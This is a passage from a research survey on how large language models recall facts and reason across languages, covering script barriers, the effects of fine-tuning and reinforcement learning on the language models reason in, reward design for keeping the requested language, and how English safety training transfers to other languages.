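Switching off parts of a model provides separate evidence that it can fail to retrieve a fact it has stored. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) studied models whose layers contain many small blocks, called experts, of which only a few process each token. One model, GLM-4.5-Air, answered 202 of ECLeKTic's 383 questions correctly in some languages but not others, and only nine correctly in all 12 languages. Some of this variation was random, particularly in low-resource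 languages. For each question with mixed results, the researchers looked for experts that the model used more when it answered correctly than when it failed. Switching off about 20 of the model's roughly 6,000 experts made it miss more than 40% of the questions it had answered correctly. The same few experts evidently helped to supply a fact in several languages, and the model used them less in the languages where it failed.

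### Language or script?

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) argue in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* that most of the barrier between languages is a barrier between scripts. They ran five reasoning models on ECLeKTic and on MultiLoKo, another collection of local questions. They then fitted a regression that controlled for the model, the fact's source language, and the model's reading comprehension in the question's language.

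A shared script raised the chance of a right answer by 12.1 points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Once the regression included script, neither belonging to the same language family nor even asking the question in the source language made a significant difference. By this estimate, a model that learned a fact in Spanish can state it in Indonesian, which also uses the Latin script, about as well as its command of Indonesian allows.

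Part of the script effect may come from the questions themselves, because rare names often have no settled spelling in another script and a translated question can be ambiguous or wrong. An experiment that kept the questions the same is less open to this objection. The researchers started the model's reasoning with the key name in its original language and compared this with a similar opening without the name. Across three models, including the name added an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 when they matched. In Qwen3 235B, it reduced the difference between same-script and cross-script questions from 6.6 points to 4.1. Unrecognised names seem to account for a good part of the barrier, but not all of it.

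Models' recall can differ even between languages that share a script. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 open models on 3,300 multiple-choice quiz questions in six languages, all in Latin script. Average accuracy was 51% in English and French, but 45% to 47% in Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch. The questions come from a French quiz site, which may favour French. These results do not contradict the regression, which allows for differences in how well a model reads each language.

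### The gap before fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues tested 12 models and found consistency ranging from 0.27 to 0.78. All 12 were base models, so fine-tuning cannot have caused those gaps, although some developers now include instruction-style examples in pretraining.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, controlled the training text in each language. They took a small model pretrained on English and continued its pretraining on Persian text, with some English mixed in to preserve what it had learned. In one version they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. They then tested whether each model could pick the right answer from five plausible options. They did no instruction tuning.

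| Persian text in training | Persian accuracy, all facts | Facts it got right in English | Facts it got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Full collection | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences naming the subjects | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

Some knowledge crossed from English. A model trained without the relevant Persian sentences scored 15.5 points higher in Persian on facts it got right in English than on facts it got wrong. The gap was only 3.4 points for the model trained with no Persian at all, so differences in question difficulty explain little of it. Most of what the model knew in English still did not carry over to Persian. The loss was not due to having less training text, because deleting unrelated sentences did no harm.

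Transfer depended heavily on how often the English text mentioned the subject. It was close to chance for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, and reached 46% to 51% for most of those with 100,000 to 10 million. Subjects from the Persian-speaking world had a median of 284 mentions, compared with 196,000 for globally known ones. Of the facts the model got right in English, it got 25.0% right in Persian when the subject was Persian-related and 41.5% when it was not.

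This was a severe test because deleting the sentences also removed the subjects' Persian names, so the model had to recognise names it had never seen in that script. But accuracy fell further, to 28.0%, when the names were put back in sentences with no useful facts. The model had only 572 million parameters, and English and Persian share no script, so larger models and closer languages may do better. Even so, pretraining alone can leave a model able to state a fact in English but not in Persian.

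### What fine-tuning changes

The remaining question is whether English fine-tuning widens the gap. In *Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared early Llama models with tuned versions on multiple-choice questions about cities and historical figures. They gave every model a worked example and limited its answers to the listed options, so the format did not handicap the base models. The table shows the change in score after tuning, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is ChatGPT's score in English in October 2023.

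| Tuned model | Base model | Chinese in tuning data | English | Chinese | Eight other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Llama 1 | No | −2.0 | −3.0 | +3.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Llama 2 | No | −10.9 | −15.1 | −6.6 |
| BayLing | Llama 1 | Yes | −13.7 | +2.1 | −9.7 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | Llama 2 | Yes | −7.9 | −11.1 | −2.3 |

Recall in English fell in every model. Llama 2 Chat lost about 12% of the base model's score in English and, on average, in the eight other languages, but more than a third in Chinese. English-centred tuning may therefore have harmed Chinese in particular, but it did not widen the gap between English and every other language. Chinese data did not reliably protect Chinese recall, which rose slightly in BayLing but fell by 11 points in Vicuna. The tuning sets also differed in much more than language, and all of these models are now several generations old.

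Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, found that tuning reduced factual recall in newer models, though they tested only English. They asked the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B for the areas of places such as lakes. The base model got 88% right. The tuned version got 59% right in its usual chat format and 58% with the base model's prompt, so the difference in prompts did not cause the drop. The older Gemma 2 27B lost only 8 points, which suggests that the size of the loss depends on how a developer tunes the model.

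Khalil and Mourad say that the tuned Gemma 3 forgot facts, because the share of questions for which at least one of its samples contained the right answer fell from 95% to 69%. But a dozen or so samples are too few to distinguish a forgotten fact from one that tuning has made very unlikely to appear. Either way, such losses make it harder to interpret the fall in Japanese encyclopaedic recall that Takase and Honda measured in Qwen2.5-32B, because part of that fall may be a general effect of tuning. Their English scores cannot show whether it is, since they covered mathematics.

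English-only tuning also does not fix failures of factual recall. Chirkova and Nikoulina found that their English-tuned Llama 2 explained the rules of sports popular in the United States well in English but often invented them in other languages.

A model that learns a fact during English fine-tuning may be unable to state it in another language. Gao and colleagues taught models that certain invented places lay on invented continents. The training included translations of the names, but the test facts appeared only in English. Of the facts that Llama 2 Chat 13B could then state in English, it could state 12% in French and none in Chinese, after subtracting the rate expected from guessing. This task required translating both the place and the continent. In a simpler test with founding dates, the figure was 26% for German and about 1% for Chinese.

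### Training models to reach what they know

Post-training can improve recall across languages even if it did not cause the gap. Bandarkar and colleagues used a few hundred examples to teach two models to consider which original name a transliterated name might stand for. Qwen3-30B improved from 18.1% to 18.9% on ECLeKTic. It gained 1.2 points in non-Latin scripts and 0.7 in Latin script, so the gap between scripts narrowed slightly. The examples taught a way of reasoning rather than the facts in the test, so the gain probably came from better use of existing knowledge. Bandarkar and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to work better but did not try it.

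Von Rad and colleagues compared four training methods on PolyFact, a collection of 58,807 facts with multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. They started from the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and the more multilingual Qwen2.5 7B. Before this training, OLMo answered correctly in all 12 languages for only 1.7% of the test facts, and Qwen for 5.3%.

SFT trained on the right answer in each language separately. A method called DCO brought the model's probabilities for the possible answers closer together across languages, while CM-Align used its English behaviour as the standard for the others. The fourth method was a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model answered each question in all 12 languages and received the reward

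$$R = \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} r_\ell + b.$$

Here $r_\ell$ is 1 for a right answer in language $\ell$, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 for anything not on the list. The bonus $b$ is 1 if all 12 answers are right and 0 otherwise. Eleven right answers and one wrong option earn 11 points, while 12 right answers earn 13, so correcting the last language adds two points instead of one. Training also compared attempts across languages rather than within each one, which concentrated it on facts that the model knew in some languages and missed in others.

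In the most useful test, the models had to write an answer without being given any options. The team used a different set of questions for this test and removed facts that overlapped with the training data. Scores are percentages, and changes are in percentage points.

| | OLMo 2, trained languages | OLMo 2, other languages | Qwen2.5, trained languages | Qwen2.5, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
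| Before training | 24.6 | 13.3 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| SFT | +1.3 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +6.3 | +4.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +11.8 | +8.9 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| GRPO | +8.4 | +5.9 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

Using English as the standard worked best for the English-centred model, while rewarding right answers across languages worked best for the multilingual one. DCO increased the number of facts that a model got right in all 12 languages the most, but it hardly helped Qwen when it had to write its own answer. SFT on the same facts gave small gains, so exposure to more facts does not explain the larger gains from the other methods. The models also improved in languages that the training did not include, which is further evidence that they already held some of the missing knowledge.

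The gaps between languages remained large after GRPO. OLMo's Arabic score more than doubled, from 7.9% to 20.7%, but its English score also rose by about 11 points from 62.9%, so the gap between them shrank only from 55 points to about 53. Some of the gain may just reflect a base model learning to answer questions.

Von Rad and colleagues gave OLMo and Qwen extra pretraining on 235.5 million tokens of translated text, mostly TED talks, with the same passages in several languages. Scores on written answers in the trained languages fell by 7.5 points for OLMo and 8.8 for Qwen. OLMo's multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the extra text disrupted how it produced answers but left its knowledge largely intact. Qwen's multiple-choice accuracy also fell, by 5.2 points in high-resource languages.

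## What does reinforcement learning with mostly English rewards do to other languages?

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for a correct final answer, whatever language it reasons in. If the model solves more problems when it reasons in English, training makes English reasoning more common, even on questions in other languages. A bonus for reasoning in the user's language can stop this, but it has reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to about half of what training would otherwise gain. Training can also change behaviour that no reward covers. One model improved greatly at maths but began answering in English when asked about passages in Indian languages.

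### Rewarding only the answer

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes out its reasoning and then a final answer. A program compares that answer with a stored solution, or runs the code the model wrote, and typically pays a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. GRPO, which von Rad and colleagues used for factual questions, has the model attempt each problem several times. It then scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

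$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. This includes the tokens that set the language.

Suppose a model attempts a Ukrainian problem eight times. It reasons in Ukrainian four times and gets one answer right, then reasons in English four times and gets three right. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each right answer scores +1 and each wrong one −1. The English attempts total +2 and the Ukrainian ones −2. Training therefore makes English reasoning more likely, even though the reward does not depend on which language the model uses.

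More generally, let $q$ be the share of attempts in English, and let $p_E$ and $p_U$ be the model's accuracy when it reasons in English and in Ukrainian. The expected reward is $q\,p_E + (1-q)\,p_U$. If $z$ is the log-odds of reasoning in English, the expected reward changes with $z$ at the rate

$$q(1-q)(p_E - p_U).$$

Training does not push the model towards English if the model is equally accurate in both languages or never tries English. The pressure is about 25 times stronger when half of the attempts are in English than when 1% are, so a drift should begin slowly and then accelerate.

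Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove more broadly that a reward for the answer alone can keep rising while the reasoning moves arbitrarily far from ordinary human language. SFT on written-out solutions limits this drift because it also trains the model on the words of the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller leave open whether switching languages counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach, but the proof does not establish by how much, so the reduction in practice has to be measured in experiments.

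### Cross-lingual collapse

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) named this drift "cross-lingual collapse". In its main example, the researchers used GRPO to train the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on a Ukrainian translation of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy rose by 17 points to 70.9%, while the share of Ukrainian words in the model's output fell to 0.3%. Most of that fall happened between steps 100 and 250, when accuracy also rose sharply.

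The researchers repeated the experiment with three models and five languages. Before training, between 76% and 99% of the words in each model's output were in the language of the problem. The table shows the share after training.

| Language of the problems | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3% | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| Japanese | 2.3% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Korean | 14.3% | 82.4% | 94.3% |
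| Thai | 1.4% | 84.1% | 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.3% |

The English-centred OLMo 2 collapsed in every language. The researchers conclude that languages with less pretraining text are more at risk. That fits the stability of Chinese and Japanese in the other two models, but it cannot explain why Llama collapsed in Ukrainian but not Thai, while Qwen did the opposite. Accuracy can also improve without a collapse, as when Llama gained 16 points in Thai while still doing most of its reasoning in Thai.

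Harder problems made collapse more likely. After 2,000 steps on GSM8K alone, Qwen2.5 kept 94% of its words in Korean. When the researchers added a harder set of problems, the share fell to 14.5%, and accuracy on MATH500, a harder test, rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. SFT on Korean solutions to the same two sets of problems kept the output about 95% Korean but reached only 30.9% on MATH500. Harder problems probably widen the gap between $p_E$ and $p_U$, because they need longer reasoning and a mistake in a weaker language can make every later step wrong.

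A collapsed model seems to solve foreign-language problems by using its English skills. Before training on Chinese problems, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 solved 46.4% of test problems in both English and Chinese, and another 35.8% only in English. After training, it solved 79.7% in both languages and 9.9% only in English, with almost no Chinese words in its output. Diskind and colleagues obtained similar gains in factual recall by changing the language of reasoning, but here training made the change permanent.

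Several remedies kept Llama's reasoning mostly in Ukrainian, but all of them reduced the gain in accuracy. Adding a bonus proportional to the share of Ukrainian words gave 62.5% accuracy and 81.6% Ukrainian. Discarding attempts that were mostly English gave 63.8% accuracy and 88.0% Ukrainian. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 gave 65.6% accuracy and 81.2% Ukrainian, presumably because the model then tried English less often. Llama had scored about 54% before this training, so the remedies preserved between 50% and 70% of the improvement.

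The drop in performance is not always so large. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an early open reasoning model, reports a test of a similar bonus on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the bonus, the language of the reasoning became steadily less consistent during training. With it, consistency stayed stable, maths scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower.

### Correct, finished and in the requested language

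A test that checks only the final answer gives a collapsed model full marks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, therefore used a stricter measure, which they call delivery. A response counts as delivered only if its answer is correct ($C$), at least half of its visible reasoning is in the requested language ($L$), and it ends without hitting the length limit or getting stuck in a loop ($T$):

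$$J = C \wedge L \wedge T.$$

They tested Qwen3-4B on 70 competition maths problems, with 16 attempts at each. Each prompt was written entirely in one language and asked the model to reason in that language. Across Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian, the released model solved 90.6% of the problems at least once, but only 35.7% in the requested language. With English prompts, it solved 92.9% at least once, all of them in English, so it was hardly worse at maths when prompted in the other languages.

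The average covers large differences between languages. The model reasoned in the requested language in more than 99% of its Chinese and Russian attempts, but in at most 0.1% of its Spanish, French and Arabic ones, where it used English instead. The larger Qwen3-8B also reasoned in Chinese when asked, but used Russian only 34.6% of the time. When asked to reason in Swedish, it solved 94.3% of the problems, but none of them in Swedish.

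Spanish and French have plenty of pretraining text, so scarcity is an unlikely cause. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) checked whether models ever reasoned in the language of the prompt. The base versions of Qwen3 did so in all 11 languages tested. In most of the post-trained versions, Chinese was the only language besides English that appeared in at least 2.5% of attempts. This difference points to post-training, but it does not show which stage was responsible, because Qwen's post-training involved much more than reinforcement learning.

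English reasoning doesn't matter to someone who wants only the final answer to a maths problem, but a student who wants to follow the steps, or a reviewer who needs to check them, may be unable to use the response if they don't read English. Asking the model to reason in another language doesn't reliably work. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a problem in English and told it to reason in Chinese, Spanish, French or Arabic, it never did so.

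### Repairing one failure and causing another

Li and colleagues next tried to make Qwen3-4B perform well in all five languages. They divided about 45,000 English maths solutions among English and the five other languages, translated them as needed, and used the 43,218 that passed their quality checks for SFT. They then applied reinforcement learning in two ways, one rewarding only correct answers and the other also rewarding responses in the right language. The table gives averages for the five non-English languages.

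| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct | Right language | Unfinished | Delivered | Delivered at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| After multilingual SFT | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 84.6% |
| Then rewarded for correctness only | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 15.4% |
| Or rewarded for correctness and language | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 60.0% | 81.7% |

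SFT almost completely corrected the choice of language, but it lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Mixing languages did not cause the drop, since accuracy on English problems fell from 86.2% to 74.5% after SFT on English alone, nearly the same as the 74.1% after multilingual SFT. Li and colleagues suggest that the new examples overwrote part of Qwen's earlier maths training. About 18.5% of the source solutions had a wrong final answer, but accuracy fell similarly in Qwen3-8B, whose data they had filtered for correctness, which suggests that these errors were not the main cause.

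SFT also caused endless loops. In one Arabic attempt, the model set up the problem correctly, then repeated a single sentence 442 times until it reached the limit of 24,576 tokens. Loops became more common in all five non-English languages, while their frequency in English hardly changed. Looping seems to depend on the language the model reasons in rather than the language of the question. After English-only SFT, loops increased substantially in Chinese and Russian, the two languages the model still reasoned in, but hardly at all in Spanish, French and Arabic, where it reasoned in English.

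Reinforcement learning removed nearly all of the loops, whichever reward Li and colleagues used, but did not turn them into solutions. With the language reward, the share of solutions delivered stayed at 60%, while finished but wrong answers in the right language rose from 18% to 39%. Because a wrong answer uses far fewer tokens than a loop, the number of delivered solutions per token, adjusted for how many tokens each language needs, rose from 73% of the English figure to 102%.

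Rewarding only correctness undid the language repair. The model again delivered no solutions in Spanish, French or Arabic, and the share of problems with solutions delivered in Russian fell to 7.1%. This model was no more accurate than the one that kept the requested language, so Qwen's return to English is harder to explain here than in the Ukrainian experiment, where English reasoning came with higher accuracy. The loops may be the reason, though Li and colleagues did not test this. At the start of reinforcement learning, a fifth of non-English attempts never finished, compared with about 3% of English ones, and unfinished attempts received little or no reward. English would then have received more reward early in training, even if the other languages could have caught up once the loops were gone.

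### How to pay for the right language

Let $C$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\ell$ be a score from 0 to 1 for how far the reasoning is in the requested language. Li and colleagues used three rewards:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = C, \qquad R_{\text{additive}} = 0.7\,C + 0.3\,\ell, \qquad R_{\text{gated}} = C\,(0.7 + 0.3\,\ell).$$

A wrong answer written entirely in the right language has $C = 0$ and $\ell = 1$, so it scores 0 under the correctness reward, 0.3 under the additive one and 0 under the gated one.

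| Response | Correctness only | Additive | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, in the right language | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Correct, in English | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Correct, in the right language | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The additive reward can favour the wrong behaviour on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time when it reasons in English and never when it reasons in Arabic. Reasoning in English receives an average reward of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, while reasoning in Arabic receives 0.3 even though every answer is wrong. Under the gated reward, reasoning in Arabic receives nothing. Li and colleagues started with the additive reward and found that wrong answers received between 44% and 82% of the total reward. They switched to the gated reward after 200 steps.

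Those percentages may make the additive reward look worse than it was. Training responds to differences between attempts, so if every attempt is in the right language, each gets the same 0.3 bonus and the bonus has no effect. In the final tests, the model delivered 83.4% of the problems at least once after the additive phase and 81.7% after the gated phase. The experiment is therefore much clearer evidence that a reward for language matters than that the reward has to be gated.

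The comparison between the two training routes is not perfectly controlled either. The gated phase had half the response limit and twice the batch size, and Li and colleagues ran each version only once. Those differences are unlikely to explain a 91-point gap in the use of the requested language.

Even a gated bonus may fail in languages where the model is much weaker. Under Li and colleagues' weights, answering in English still yields a higher average reward if accuracy in the requested language is less than 70% of accuracy in English. A model that solves 60% of problems in English would have to solve at least 42% in the other language for the bonus to keep it answering in that language. All five languages in this experiment have a lot of text online, so the model probably stayed above that threshold.

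*Think Natively* (2025) also combined rewards for accuracy and language, and reports that it "almost overcomes the trade-off" between them. After two rounds of training, its models solved more problems in the language of the question than the original models had solved in any language. This comparison includes the general benefit of further maths training, so the language requirement may still have lowered accuracy relative to the same training without it.

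### When the language survives without a reward

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers does not always make a model return to reasoning in English. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. On 1,000 Greek questions, the original models never reasoned in Greek, but after SFT they did so about 98% of the time. The Alibaba model, a version of Qwen3.6, still reasoned in Greek 98.2% of the time after reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy. That training also rewarded the model for following explicit instructions about which language to reason in, which may have helped keep its reasoning in Greek.

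The Greek and Qwen3-4B models both started reinforcement learning with nearly all of their reasoning in the right language, so a difference in that starting share cannot explain the different outcomes. The advantage of English may have been smaller for the Greek model, which had no comparable problem with loops. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also used a larger model and did SFT with LoRA rather than full fine-tuning. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

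The program that checks the answers can give English an advantage. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, so 114.200 means one hundred and fourteen thousand two hundred. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their checker read it as 114.2 and marked the answer wrong. The error affected only five of 1,100 maths answers, but it penalised the model specifically for following Greek conventions. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) found that checkers requiring an exact match mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and do so at different rates in different languages. If a model is right 60% of the time in both English and Greek, but the checker rejects one in ten of its correct Greek answers, its measured accuracy in Greek is 54%. Training would then push the model towards English even though it is equally accurate in both languages.

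Small differences in accuracy between training methods also call for caution. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one SFT run, changing only the random seed, the score varied by up to 7.7 points, more than many of the accuracy losses that researchers attribute to reasoning in another language. The choice of language was much more stable, and the model reasoned almost entirely in Greek in all three runs.

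### Losses outside the rewarded tasks

Reinforcement learning can change the language of the final answer as well as the language of the reasoning. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) studied a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. Its SFT data was 64% English and 36% Indic, and after SFT it nearly always answered in the right script. They then trained it with GRPO on maths, structured data formats, workplace software tasks and multiple-choice questions, using rewards that did not depend on language.

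The model's score on MATH, an English maths test, rose by 36.1 points. On XQuAD, where the model has to copy the answer to a question from a supplied passage, its overlap with the reference answer (F1) rose by 11.7 points in English but fell by 19.3 in Indian languages (XQuAD-Indic), where the share of answers written in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. An English answer shares almost no words with a Hindi reference, so the model may often have found the right phrase but answered in the wrong language. Raj and colleagues regraded the answers to allow for extra words around the right phrase, which barely changed the score, but they did not translate the English answers to check their meaning.

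The maths gain is also less impressive than it looks, because training may mostly have taught the model to present its answers in the expected form. The test requires the final answer to be inside a special box. The share of responses with a boxed answer rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. The increase in boxing alone accounts for (0.916 − 0.552) × 91.1, or about 33, of the points gained.

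Many Indic scores improved, including those for multiple-choice knowledge tests and translation, so the training did not simply damage performance in Indian languages. Raj and colleagues propose uneven reward coverage as the cause. They suggest that rewards earned mostly on English tasks improve English broadly, even on unrewarded tasks, whereas Indic tasks improve mainly when they resemble the training tasks, which copying a phrase from a Hindi passage does not.

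The rewards may also have favoured English more directly. A structured-data task can be completed with English field names, and a workplace task with English commands. When the model answered the same prompt in both Latin and Indic script, the Latin-script answers received rewards that were 0.168 higher on average. Nearly all of the difference came from those two kinds of task, and almost none from maths. But the answers also differed in length and correctness, so this association does not show that the script itself caused the higher rewards. The gap also shrank to 0.066 when Raj and colleagues included very short answers.

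They also trained a second branch from the same starting model, adding tasks that required following instructions in Indian languages. For those tasks, the reward was

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{language}} - 0.3\,R_{\text{repetition}}.$$

The language term applied only to the final answer, so the model could still reason in English. The table compares the two branches, with XQuAD scored by exact match.

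| Test | Before | First branch | Branch with Indic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.7 | 84.8 | 86.8 |
| XQuAD-English | 47.0 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| XQuAD-Indic | 18.8 | 12.9 | 32.0 |
| Instruction following in Hindi | 52.7 | 50.6 | 72.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (English knowledge) | 66.7 | 77.3 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 51.4 | 61.3 | 48.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 72.9 | 74.4 | 65.4 |

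The second branch recovered the Indic losses and kept the gain on MATH, but it did worse on programming, competition maths and English knowledge than the model had before any reinforcement learning. It also wasn't consistently better at using the right script. On one translated instruction-following test, the share of output in the right script fell from 95.1% to 84.6% even though the task score rose.

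This result is compatible with the reward-coverage hypothesis but doesn't rule out other explanations. The second branch differed in its tasks, reward terms, number of attempts per problem and method of scaling rewards. The new Indic tasks might have produced the recovery without any language bonus. Raj and colleagues also ran each branch only once and scored the models in separate rounds of testing several weeks apart.

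A reward that covers the whole answer can still do harm. In a later stage of training, Raj and colleagues continued from the second branch, using another model to judge answer quality. Within 20 steps, the F1 score on XQuAD-Indic fell from 50.4 to 17.7, while the score on a test of following instructions about Indic passages rose by about four points. The judge may have scored fuller answers higher than short quotations, though the researchers did not test that. Training the model to imitate its earlier version restored the XQuAD-Indic score to 47.1 in another 20 steps. The quick recovery suggests that the judge-based training had suppressed the skill rather than erased it.

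### Which language to reason in, and which to train on

Dobler and colleagues trained nine models, whereas most of these studies trained one or two. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on automatically generated logic and maths puzzles in 11 languages. The language of the puzzles and the language of the reasoning were varied separately. A correct answer earned 1 point, plus half a point if the reasoning was in the rewarded language, either English or the puzzle's language. Wrong answers earned nothing, as in Li and colleagues' gated design.

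English was usually the better language to reason in. When the researchers tested models in the language of their training puzzles, those rewarded for English reasoning scored between 1.3 and 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the model. The advantage was largest in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili and smaller in French, German, Chinese and Japanese. The loss from reasoning in a language other than English was modest compared with the 10 points or more lost in some earlier work, which forced models to reason in languages they had little training in using that way. But the averages leave out cases where a model almost never used the language to begin with, since a bonus cannot reinforce behaviour that never occurs. They may therefore understate the loss for the weakest languages.

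Although the training always rewarded reasoning in English, English puzzles were often not the best ones to train on. Swahili scores rose by 32.2 points after training on Swahili puzzles, 20.5 after Telugu puzzles and 17.3 after English ones. French scores rose by 25.6 points after training on French puzzles, 24.6 after Spanish and 21.8 after English. Korean was not used in training, but Korean scores rose by 26.3 points after training on either Russian or Japanese puzzles, compared with 23.5 after English ones. These figures are averages over all nine models, on kinds of puzzle that appeared in training. On new kinds of puzzle, the gains were smaller and training in the test language was no longer consistently best.

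Leaving English out of the training also hurt performance. On hard maths problems, which were not part of the training, the released Qwen3-4B lost an average of 15.7 points in the language it had trained on and 20.7 points in other languages. Training on English puzzles avoided most of this loss. The base version gained about 14 points on the same problems, so the damage seems to affect skills that Qwen's own post-training had added. Li and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their SFT runs. Training the released Qwen3 models on Swahili or Telugu puzzles also caused severe losses on puzzles with English content, although the models still did well in the training language. Dobler and colleagues used one random seed and the same settings for every model, and they suggest that better tuning might reduce some of these losses.

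## Do refusals learned in English hold in other languages?

Safety training in English also makes a model safer in other languages, but the protection is uneven and can be very weak in languages that pretraining barely covered. How well it transfers depends partly on the behaviour. English training has reduced insults, threats and obscenities in the text models produce when continuing a passage, across many languages. Refusals have transferred less reliably. To refuse, a model has to recognise that a user wants help with something harmful, such as fraud, and decline.

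Developers often depend on refusals transferring from English to other languages because most safety data is in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets contained only English.

### Less toxic text in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six base models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, in 17 languages, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. The table gives the share of prompts for which a classifier rated at least one continuation toxic.

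| Model | Before | After English preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

This is a strict measure, because one toxic continuation in 25 is enough to count. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, mGPT's figures would correspond to a fall from about 2.5% to 0.16% per continuation. The improvement was smaller in the four larger models, but this is weak evidence that larger models transfer less, because the training methods also differed. Li and colleagues trained the two smallest models in full but used small adapters for the larger ones, which changed under 2% of the parameters. The training also made the text less natural. Its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the wording is to another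 language model, rose by between 13% and 37%.

To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues examined the feed-forward blocks of mGPT. Each block adds up the contributions of thousands of neurons:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \sigma(k_j \cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is the vector entering the block, $k_j$ is the pattern that neuron $j$ responds to, and $v_j$ is what it adds to the output when active. The function $\sigma$ turns the match between $k_j$ and $x$ into an activation $a_j$. Using English data, the researchers identified 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic concepts and were active on prompts that led to toxic text. Several of these neurons each raised the probability of related words in many languages, and the group as a whole responded to toxic prompts in many languages. Manually reducing the 36 neurons' activations, without training, lowered the average toxicity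 score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English preference tuning also reduced their activity in every language.

This is a case of transfer through shared parameters. Earlier work on English found that preference tuning suppresses the activation of the neurons involved in writing toxic text but leaves the model able to write it.

Toxicity tended to fall more in languages whose representations in mGPT were closer to those of English. Li and colleagues measured this closeness by how often the model's internal vector for a sentence could be used to pick out its English translation. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages. The reduction was largest in Germanic and Romance languages and smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data.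 With so few languages, the effect of scarce text is hard to separate from that of distance from English. The study included no truly low-resource languages, because the toxicity classifier did not support any.

Krasnodębska and colleagues later trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, then tested it for toxicity in 12 languages. On the same set of provocative prompts, the average rate of harmful output fell from 18.1% to 1.0% when the training data was all English, and to 2.2% when it covered all 12 languages equally. On a second toxicity test, both versions scored 3.0%. Adding other languages to the training data therefore did not reduce harmful output further, at least in widely written European languages.

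### Teaching refusal in twelve languages

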